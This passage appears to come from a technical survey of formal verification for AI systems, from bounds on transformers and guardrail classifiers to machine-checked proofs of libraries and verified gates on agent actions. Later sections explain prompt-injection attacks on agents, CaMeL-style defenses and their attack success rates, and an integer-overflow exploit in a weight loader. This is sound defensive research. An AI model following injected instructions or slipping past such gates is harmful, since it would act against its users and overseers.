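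*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to construct such an approximation for a one-layer transformer. The method uses a large table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, where each cell holds the model's output for that combination. If the rows follow a few common patterns, a standard matrix calculation turns the table into a small automaton, with a limit on the error for strings up to the chosen length.

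The size of the table makes this impractical for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token beginnings and as many endings, so the table would have more than 10²⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and have not applied the method to a real transformer.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as a given automaton, using only samples from the model. This would suit models whose weights are secret, but its conclusions hold with high probability and are not proofs. As stated, the test must accept whenever the distance between the two distributions is below a threshold and reject whenever it is above. No finite number of samples can do this reliably when the distance is very close to the threshold, so the guarantee needs at least a gap between the distances the test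 must accept and those it must reject.

### Transformers with Lipschitz limits

Lipschitz limits like those in LipNeXt are harder to impose on transformers. Ordinary attention has no fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input, because the product of a query and a key changes faster as the vectors get longer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention layers and kept the weights within set limits throughout training.

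Researchers trained transformers with 145 million weights to predict the next token of web text. An ordinary model predicted 39.4% of tokens correctly, while one with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21.2%. The researchers could match the ordinary model's accuracy only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴. At that bound, even a margin of 10 between the two highest scores would give a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to be useful.

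The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower than 10²⁶⁴, because Newhouse and colleagues calculate their bound by combining the worst cases of the model's separate parts. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. This suggests the model behaves much more moderately than its bound implies, but a measurement on one batch does not prove that it does so on all inputs.

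Better training methods could also help. For a simpler network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, the researchers matched the accuracy of ordinary training, about 45%, with a bound of 15.2 instead of 7,618.8. Agarwal and colleagues are more pessimistic about transformers, arguing that a low limit prevents attention from concentrating sharply on the right token, as many tasks require. The drop from 39.4% to 21.2% is consistent with this but does not show that attention is the cause.

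### Compact proofs from understanding a model

All the guarantees above depend on treating the weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a trained network computes its answers, and this knowledge can shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested the idea on one-layer transformers with no feedforward networks, trained to return the largest number in a list.

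For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, we can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. If we know that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output, we can instead compare the attention scores of each pair of different numbers for each possible query. This takes about 129,000 comparisons, plus a check that the copying works. From these results we can calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

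Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. They also found that the less accurate the explanation of how the model works, the weaker the limit. But real weights never match the explanation exactly. The differences look like noise, and the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way at each step. The researchers identified the accumulation of these errors as a key obstacle, and were also unable to shorten the copying part of the proof by much.

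Later work has mostly stayed with small models or narrow claims. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short calculation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to certify that findings about how a model processes one input also hold in a neighborhood of that input. Its models range from a transformer with 1,218 weights to GPT-2 small.

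Compact proofs can establish that a model's answers are correct, which robustness proofs cannot do. But they require a precise definition of a correct answer, and nobody has one for deciding whether a request is harmful.

### Linear probes

The most favourable case for verification is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, the vectors the model computes internally. Developers can train one to detect, for example, whether a conversation is about making weapons. If h is the activation vector, the probe computes the score

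w · h + b,

where w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. It raises a flag if the score is positive.

Suppose h moves by a vector d of length at most r. The score changes by w · d, which is lowest when d points in the opposite direction to w. The change is then −r|w|, where |w| is the length of w, so the score over the whole ball of radius r cannot fall below

w · h + b − r|w|.

With a score of 2 and |w| = 4, the lower limit is 2 − 4r, so the probe is guaranteed to raise the flag for every r below 0.5. This limit is exact, because at r = 0.5 there is a point where the score is 0. A computer can calculate it almost instantly, even for a vector with thousands of numbers, regardless of the size of the model that produces the activations.

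But the proof starts from the activations, and an attacker chooses the text. A slight rewording of a request may move the activations by much more than 0.5, and then the guarantee does not apply. There may also be points inside the ball that no text can produce. To connect the guarantee to the text, we would have to bound how much the layers before the probe can amplify a change, which no method in this section can do for large models. For example, if those layers had a Lipschitz constant of 10, the probe's classification would be guaranteed to stay the same for changes of up to 0.05 in the vectors that represent the text. With a constant of 10²⁶⁴, the guarantee would cover only changes too small to matter.

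### Guardrail classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of proof to guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harm. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last step, which calculates a weighted sum of the final activations and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. In the Llama classifier, this step uses about 4,000 of the 8 billion weights.

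The researchers collected the activations for 10,000 toxic texts and enclosed them in boxes rotated to fit the data closely. They found the lowest score in each box, which lies at a corner, and checked whether it was above the threshold for flagging a text.

Every box failed verification for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues interpret this as proof of safety holes that testing alone could miss. Their own results weaken that interpretation, because the classifiers gave some of the original toxic texts scores as low as 0.002. Any box that contains a misclassified text must fail, and running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same errors. The other failing points are hard to interpret because nobody can turn them back into text.

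The researchers also fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. They tried a threshold that balances the two types of error and a lower one that catches every harmful text in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same. The table compares the calculated shares with the results on that test set.

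| Classifier and threshold | Calculated share above threshold | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, lower | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, lower | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 | 3 |

The calculated shares do not reliably show how well the classifiers work. Llama did best on the test set by a wide margin but has a lower calculated share than GPT-2. The formula for the share is exact for a Gaussian distribution, but real activations may not follow one, and the fit for Llama had to leave out correlations between coordinates. At the lower threshold, BERT has a perfect share but flags 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

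Llama's activations were also the hardest to enclose in a box. A single box built from 9,900 of the toxic texts contained the activations of only 23% of the held-out toxic texts. So a developer who chose a classifier because its activations were easy to enclose in boxes might end up with a less accurate one.

### Bounds for a single prompt

Another way to restrict the inputs is to consider only one prompt. The verifier then doesn't need to define which texts count as similar, and it can run the model as it is instead of bounding its layers. Only the output remains uncertain, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it calculates.

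*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that explores these possible outputs and gives guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a given property. Suppose it has found responses with a total probability of 0.90 that satisfy the property and 0.04 that violate it. The unexplored responses have a total probability of 0.06, so the true probability must be between 0.90 and 0.96. Further exploration narrows the range. Random sampling would give only an estimate that could vary between runs.

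*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly gives formal bounds on the probability that a fixed prompt produces a harmful output. A trained classifier or a human moderator decides which outputs count as harmful, so any mistakes they make affect the bound. *BEAVER* also relies on a separate check of each response. This reliance is less of a problem when a program can easily check the property, such as whether the response contains a particular password.

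If only a limited set of prompts matters, these methods could help a developer decide whether to release a model. They offer much less protection against an attacker, who can choose any of the 10²⁰ variants of a 20-word request, each of which would need its own calculation.

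## Verifying the ordinary software around a model

Somebody wrote each part of the code around a language model for a purpose, whereas it is hard to say what any single weight in the model is for. People also know how to state useful properties of parsers, decompressors and operating-system kernels, such as never writing outside a buffer. Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying such software was the labor of writing the proofs.

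### How a proof assistant handles a program

In a proof assistant, the author of a proof can use any fact about the program that they can prove. Take the earlier loop that adds 1 to both a and b while a is below 100, where intervals alone led to a false alarm about a table access. The author of a proof can simply write down the missing fact:

a = b and a ≤ 100.

This is a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the loop test. It holds at first because both variables are 0. If it holds before a pass and a is below 100, it still holds after the pass because both variables rise by 1. When the loop ends, a is at least 100 and, by the invariant, at most 100, so b is exactly 100 and the table access is safe.

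Somebody has to think of a suitable invariant for every loop in the program, although nobody had to build an abstract domain that can express a = b. In real code, the invariants describe pointers, buffers and linked data structures.

The best-known such proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its C code meets a detailed specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Nearly half of that time went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Still, at the overall rate of 435 lines per person-year, a proof of SGLang's 300,000 lines would take about 690 person-years.

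Klein's team also restricted the program. They designed the kernel and the proof together, much as Airbus's coding rules suited Astrée. The verified version ran on one processor core and kept interrupts off most of the time, so nothing could change its data halfway through an operation. It left memory allocation to the programs running on top of it, and its programmers avoided some features of C, such as pointers to local variables.

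### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal verification company. They took each library's specification from its fuzz tests instead of writing one.

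A fuzz test is a short program that accepts arbitrary bytes and passes them to a library. A fuzzer runs it on millions of inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code, and changes them slightly to make more. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for over 1,000 open-source projects.

The person who writes a fuzz test expects that no input will crash it. Anthropic and Theorem turned this expectation into a theorem, which reads roughly as follows:

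For every string of bytes shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally when it receives that string as input.

The number of such strings has more than 150 million digits. If the test includes an assertion, such as that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, the theorem covers that too.

To state the theorem precisely, the researchers needed a mathematical model of the computer. They compiled the programs for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly small instruction set. The model defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. For example, one instruction reads a byte from the address held in a register, and the run ends in an error if the program is not allowed to read that address. Ruling out this error means proving that the address is valid every time the processor reaches the instruction, which usually requires an invariant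 for the surrounding loop. The model also describes how Linux responds when the program asks for input or memory.

Claude wrote the proofs in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. Rocq's kernel, which accepts or rejects finished proofs, then checked them against the theorems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

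### How a failed proof exposes a bug

Suppose a program loads a model's weights from a file. The file begins with an 8-byte count, n, of the items that follow, and each item takes 64 bytes in memory. The program requests a buffer of 64n bytes and writes the items into it one by one.

The processor multiplies 64-bit integers, so the result wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If an attacker sets n to 2⁵⁸ + 1, the true product is 2⁶⁴ + 64, so the program requests only 64 bytes and the second item lands outside the buffer.

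Someone trying to prove the program safe would run into this bug without looking for it. They have to show that item i, counting from 0, fits in the buffer, meaning that 64(i + 1) is at most the buffer's size. They know that i is less than n and that the size is the remainder when 64n is divided by 2⁶⁴. The inequality would follow if n were below 2⁵⁸, but nothing in the program guarantees that. Any n of 2⁵⁸ or more might crash the program. Adding a check that rejects values of n above, say, a million fixes the bug and provides the bound needed for the proof.

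A fuzzer that chose n at random would need about 17 billion tries on average to get a wrapped product below one gigabyte. Real fuzzers do better because they try unusual values more often, but they can still miss such cases. In 2024, researchers at Databricks reported a bug of this kind in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. When a library needed a fix, the proof applies to the fixed version, so people running the old version have no guarantee.

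### What Claude's proofs cover

The project covers 239 fuzz tests from the 123 libraries. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a compiled program with 18,000 instructions.

The researchers accepted almost any program but restricted the environment heavily. Besides the limit on input size, each program runs as a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory, and contains all the library code it uses. OpenNET adds that the model leaves out hardware faults. The guarantee covers a library only as the fuzz test uses it, so it doesn't extend to applications that call the same functions in a different order or call functions that no test reaches.

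These results make it hard to tell how often the method would succeed on a randomly chosen library. The 123 libraries are a small share of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, and Claude failed on some of its targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets as a kind of open challenge. It is also publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, so other people can run the checker on them.

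For most of the libraries, the property proved is only that the program doesn't fail. A decompressor that always returned an empty file could pass unless the fuzz test contained an assertion that checked the output. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the format. This was possible because the standard already defines correct output.

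Python has no such standard, which made another part of the project harder to specify. The team generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, together with a proof that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the usual interpreter, behaves. No proof could show that the description itself was accurate, so they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in about 850, which OpenNET says were known edge cases.

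### From RISC-V to x86

Few servers use RISC-V processors, and most servers and PCs use x86. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a proof for x86. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of an x86 program that contains glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic and its partner V12 had started the work in mid-September.

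The x86 instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V, and glibc is much more complicated than musl, the C library that Anthropic and Theorem had used. Even a very small program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own code with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. At startup, glibc also selects versions of some functions to suit the processor. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl, while the version glibc selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

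Zellic made the problem manageable by restricting the environment even more tightly than Anthropic had. The proof assumes the exact processor of the team's development machine, a single thread, and no interference from other programs. On a different processor, glibc might run different code, which the proof doesn't cover. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, but limits what the program may output before the crash.

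Both projects worked on machine code instead of C. Leip argues that this shrinks the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold. A proof about C, such as Astrée's, applies to the running program only if the compiler is correct, whereas a proof about machine code also rules out errors that the compiler introduced. The same approach works for programs in any language, because they all end up as the same kinds of instructions.

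### Keeping people in charge of the specification

Fuzz tests are a convenient source of specifications, but they capture little of what a program should do. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had people write more detailed specifications. liblzma is the compression library behind the xz file format. Its decoder rebuilds a file partly by copying from its earlier output. For example, if the output so far is "ab", an instruction to go back two characters and copy six gives "abababab", because copied characters can themselves be copied. The decoder keeps recent output in a buffer that wraps around at the end. An instruction that reaches back too far, or an error in the wrapping, could make the decoder read the wrong memory.

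People wrote and reviewed a contract for each function. The contract states what must be true when the function starts and what will be true if it returns, including how its result compares with a mathematical model of the decoder. Agents running in Claude Code then wrote the proofs but could not change the contracts. If an agent found a goal impossible to prove, it had to explain why and propose a specific correction, which a person accepted or rejected.

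The agents completed 27 proofs, 22 of them within the decoder. The longest proof covers a single 338-line function, runs to 183,268 lines, and took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. The work also revealed that in one case the code adds zero to a null pointer, which the C standard leaves undefined.

This project restricted the program more than the machine-code projects did. The team considered SQLite, Lua and Brotli but found them too large or too dependent on C features that their tools did not support. Even in liblzma they had to rewrite the main function, which used an unusual trick for jumping into the middle of a loop. They left out the code for compressing files and for reading the outer layer of the xz format. The proofs also don't show that the decoder always finishes, so they don't rule out a malicious file that keeps it running forever.

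Shlyakhtun and colleagues mention the 2024 attack on xz, in which someone hid a backdoor in its release files. Their proofs would not have stopped it, because the attacker used the release and build process and did not need a memory error in the decoder.

Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code also relies on people for the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied it to the unmodified machine code of libsignal, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. They proved much more than the absence of crashes, including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of machine instructions. Those specifications and definitions are three times as long as the whole seL4 kernel,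 and they have to be right for the proofs to be meaningful.

### What cheap proofs change

Proof assistants could always handle a wide range of programs, but a person had to supply the invariants. Astrée could find invariants by itself, but only because its designers had spent years adding abstract domains for one family of programs. A language model with a proof checker avoids much of this trade-off between generality and automation. The 123 libraries in Anthropic's project come from separate teams with no common coding rules, and nobody built a new abstract domain for each. The method is sound and largely automatic, but by Rice's theorem it is still incomplete, and in practice this means Claude fails on some targets.

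The proofs themselves have not become shorter.

| Verified code | Size | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line |
| liblzma's main decoding function | 338 lines of C | 183,268 | 542 per line |
| A binary in Anthropic's project | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

The ratio for liblzma looks worse than it is because the 338 lines use abbreviations that expand to 1,934 lines, but there are still 95 lines of proof for each expanded line. Long proofs matter less when nobody has to write or read them, but they are slower to check. For liblzma, checking one file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory, and the team used more agents to make the finished proofs faster to check.

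Making proofs easier to produce does not remove the restrictions on the environment. Without some of them, the theorem would be false, because a program with a fixed amount of memory may well fail on a large enough input. Others keep the model of the computer small enough for people to write and check. A proof that covered several threads or any x86 processor would need a larger model and more work from the prover.

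People also still have to choose which property to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the part that still needs experts, but the evidence supports them. The quickest projects had a ready source for their specifications. Anthropic had fuzz tests and a public standard. Theorem's earlier project, *lf-lean*, reported a 350-fold speedup over manual verification on translations from Rocq to Lean, where one recipe could generate the specification for every task. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes deriving specifications for encryption code from published standards.

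### File loaders and tokenizers

These projects all concern general-purpose libraries, so their relevance to AI depends on how closely the code in an inference stack resembles those libraries. File loaders are very similar because they read untrusted data, usually in a single thread, and mostly need the property that Claude proved for libexpat and other libraries. The 64 MB limit is less of a problem for loaders because they only have to interpret a short header and can copy the rest, which for Kimi K3 would be 1.4 terabytes of weights at half a byte each.

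For software that loads model weights, the choice of file format matters more to safety than a proof about the loader. Safetensors, a common format for weights, has a header that lists where each table of numbers starts and ends. It would be useful to prove that the loader rejects any file in which these tables overlap or lie outside the file. Loading a file in the older pickle format can make Python run arbitrary code, so even a loader proven to follow that format correctly is unsafe.

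Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, also suit this approach. Many use byte-pair encoding, which starts with each byte as its own token and repeatedly merges two neighboring tokens into one. Decoding joins the bytes of all the tokens. A merge never changes the joined bytes, so decoding always gives back the original text. Each merge also reduces the number of tokens by one, so encoding a text of n bytes always ends after at most n − 1 merges.

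This short proof covers the algorithm for every text. A proof about a real tokenizer would be much longer, because programmers optimize the code heavily, and some tokenizers alter the text before splitting it. De Moura, who created Lean, describes an encouraging precedent in which an AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data for every input below 1 GiB. The theorem covers only the Lean version, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to switch to it.

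### Sandboxes and Python code

A sandbox should prevent the code inside it from reading or changing anything outside, which is a clear property to prove. But sandboxes are hard to verify because they can depend on a lot of code. A container, for example, depends on the whole Linux kernel, which is thousands of times longer than seL4. In 2021, Shih-Wei Li and colleagues at Columbia University reduced the amount of code they had to verify by restructuring KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. They moved everything that protects one virtual machine from another into a core of about 3,800 lines, and proved that the core keeps the machines' data separate even if an attacker controls the rest of KVM.

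Relying on the Python interpreter to contain model-written code would be riskier. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents translate CPython's functions into Lean, test each translation against the original and prove facts about it. The work has covered 16% of CPython so far and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs allow ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

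Andrews and Zhang's work also shows why an inference engine such as SGLang, which is mostly Python, would be hard to verify. A proof about a Python program needs a definition of what Python does, and they point out that in practice the definition is whatever CPython does.

Developers can avoid some of this by separating the decisions an engine makes from the code that carries them out. For example, an engine stores intermediate results for each user's request in pages of GPU memory. Suppose it keeps one list of free pages and one list for each request. If no page is ever on two lists, no request can overwrite another's data. No page is on two lists at the start, when every page is free, and this stays true as long as each operation moves a page between lists rather than copying it. A developer could write this bookkeeping in a language that suits verification and leave the rest of the engine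 as it is. Engines that let requests share pages to save memory would need a more complicated invariant.

### GPU code

GPU code is the hardest part of an inference stack to verify, and it performs most of the computation. Just three threads of ten steps each can interleave in about 5.6 trillion ways, and a GPU runs many thousands of threads at once. Researchers can prove properties of concurrent programs without listing every order, and they have done so for operating system kernels that run on several processor cores. But such proofs have to account for everything that other threads might do to shared memory.

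Many GPU programs follow a pattern that makes this easier. If thread i writes only to cell i of the output, and no thread reads a cell that another one writes, the order of execution makes no difference. A proof that two arbitrary threads never interfere with each other then covers any number of threads. GPUVerify, a tool that Adam Betts and colleagues published in 2012, uses this idea. The fastest programs for attention are less regular, because groups of threads share fast memory and have to wait for each other at the right moments.

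The approach that worked for RISC-V would also be difficult to copy. NVIDIA documents an intermediate language for its GPUs in detail, but not the machine code they execute. A proof could only extend down to the intermediate language, and would have to assume that NVIDIA's compiler translates it into machine code correctly.

Rounding makes it harder to specify the right answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPU programs often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so two correct programs can return different results. A specification therefore has to state how much error is acceptable. For a language model, nobody knows exactly how much error in one layer would change the output text.

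## Verifying the check on an AI agent's actions

An AI agent affects the world by calling tools, such as functions that send an email, delete a file or make a payment. The model only writes the request for a tool call, and ordinary code carries it out. Developers can put an action gate into that code and prove properties of the gate without proving anything about the model. The proof holds whatever the model's weights are, even if someone trained the model to misbehave.

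Suppose a company wants no payment above 100 to go out without a person's approval. The gate needs only a few lines:

```
def gate(payment):
    if payment.amount > 100 and not approved(payment):
        return "refuse"
    return "execute"
```

The proof has two cases. If the amount is above 100 and nobody has approved the payment, the gate refuses it. Otherwise, the amount is at most 100 or somebody has approved it, so executing the payment cannot break the rule. The rule covers each payment separately and sets no limit on the total.

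This proof assumes that the agent can send money only through the gate, which the sandbox must enforce. It also assumes that `approved` is true only when a person has approved this payment, so the model must not be able to set it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from statements the model generates. Each approval also works only once, so the agent needs a new one to retry a failed payment.

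*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function that reads the proposed call and the current data, changes nothing, and returns "allow" or "reject". If the gate itself crashes, the designers let the call go ahead to avoid rejecting legitimate actions by mistake. Proving the payment rule for such a gate would therefore also require proving that the gate never crashes.

### Switching to a simple controller

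Control engineers have used a similar division of labor since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be impossible to verify, normally runs the machine. When a monitor detects danger, it switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed maneuver, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

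*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a one-line rule for switching between the complex controller and the backup. The monitor predicts the machine's next state under the complex controller's command. If that state lies in a safe set S, the command goes ahead, and otherwise the backup takes over. Engineers have to choose S so that the backup, starting anywhere in S, keeps the machine in S. A machine that starts in S can then never leave it, because at each step either the monitor has checked that the next state is in S or the backup is in control.

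The size of S determines how much freedom the complex controller has. Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 20 meters per second. If its brakes slow it by 5 meters per second every second, it needs 40 meters to stop. If engineers can prove only that the brakes slow it by 4 meters per second every second, they have to allow 50 meters, and the backup controller starts braking 10 meters earlier than it needs to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic limitation of Simplex. Its method reduces the limitation by calculating the safe region for the current situation and choosing between several backup controllers.

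Checks during operation can sometimes replace a proof of the backup. Using such checks, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks never collide, even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

The payment gate's backup is to do nothing, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight. Because an unpaid bill can usually wait, the gate is much simpler to verify than most Simplex systems. Doing nothing can still cause harm, for example if an agent cancels a customer's old booking and the gate then refuses to pay for the new one, leaving the customer with no booking.

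### Computing a shield

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues add a shield that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. They compute the shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, treating the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move.

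Consider a robot beside a river, on a grid with two rows:

```
column    1      2      3      4      5      6
bank      flat   flat   steep  steep  steep  steep
river     .      .      .      .      .      waterfall
```

The robot can walk along the bank, stand still, or step down into the river in any column. It can climb out only in columns 1 and 2. If it drifts, the current carries it one or two columns to the right, and the waterfall destroys it.

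To compute the shield, we start with a list of lost cells that contains only the waterfall. We then add every cell where each available action might lead to a lost cell, and repeat until nothing changes:

- In the first round we add columns 4 and 5 of the river, where the robot can only drift and might reach the waterfall at once.
- In the second round we add column 3, from which the robot drifts to column 4 or 5.
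- In the third round we add nothing, because the robot can still climb out of columns 1 and 2.

The shield allows an action only if it cannot lead to a lost cell. It therefore forbids stepping into the river in columns 3 to 6 and drifting from columns 1 and 2. A robot in column 3 is still undamaged, but no controller is guaranteed to save it, so the shield has to act before the robot gets there. The calculation does not depend on how the robot learns.

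Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. For every action a shield blocks, some environment that fits the model could turn that action into a violation. A less precise model therefore makes the shield stricter. If we knew that the current always carried the robot exactly one column, the shield would let it drift from column 1 to column 2. But if we were wrong, the robot might drift to column 3 instead, and the shield wouldn't have blocked the move.

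The paper's example is a 100-liter water tank with a valve that must stay in each position for at least three seconds. While the valve is open, up to 2 liters can flow in each second and possibly none will flow out, so opening it can add 6 liters before the controller may close it again. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Even this small problem leads to a game with 602 states.

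Nobody has a comparable model of everything an agent might cause with a web browser and a company's email. The payment rule doesn't require predicting these effects, because the gate can always refuse an action, and refusing never leads to an unapproved payment.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

Agents often read text from strangers, such as emails and web pages. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL as a defense.

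Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but cannot call any tools. An interpreter runs the plan. If a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, the plan might look like this:

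```
mail   = find_email("latest invoice from the plumber")
amount = extract("amount due", mail)
payee  = extract("account number", mail)
send_payment(payee, amount)
```

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a fifth line to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the email. It could still change the amount or the account number. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries this record over to any value computed from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy on the arguments and their records. A policy could apply the payment rule to the amount and require approval whenever the account number comes from an email.

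Researchers commonly test such defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with injected instructions. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models in its original evaluation. The agents also completed fewer tasks, with drops of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. In the main configuration, the completion rate fell from 84% to 77%.

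*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo to systems in which agents call other agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The researchers switched off CaMeL's security policies, so this result comes from separating the plan from the data. They also showed that CaMeL's guarantee for each agent does not extend to the whole system, because text that one agent treats as data can reach another as an instruction. A protocol that keeps data and instructions separate between agents reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. It made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

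Critics have mostly focused on what CaMeL leaves unproved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions, that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the policies are ordinary Python functions, which CaMeL does not formally verify. Each policy also checks only one call at a time, at runtime.

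CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before it runs. It translates the plan into a finite model and uses a model checker to test that model against rules such as "no payment may go to a recipient taken from an untrusted source". If a plan fails, the privileged model receives an example of the failure and can repair the plan. The check treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also cannot compare an amount with 100 when the amount is still in an unread email. For the rule about payment amounts, it could require an approval step before every payment, or leave the comparison to CaMeL's check at run time.

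### Cedar: rules without loops

The payment gate above is easy to verify because it has one rule. A real company may have hundreds, written by different people, and needs to know what they allow in combination. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes it possible to answer such questions automatically. In Cedar, the payment rule could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SendPayment", resource);

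forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendPayment", resource)
when   { context.amount > 100 }
unless { context.approved };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. The order of the policies makes no difference.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, left general loops out of the language. Each condition is a fixed combination of comparisons, membership tests and logical operators, so a tool can translate it exactly into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then settle questions about the policies. To check the payment rule, we ask the solver for a request that the policies allow, with an amount above 100 and no approval. The policies allow a payment only if

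not (amount > 100 and not approved),

and we are looking for one where

amount > 100 and not approved.

Both cannot be true, so the solver reports that no such request exists. This proves the rule for every amount and every user.

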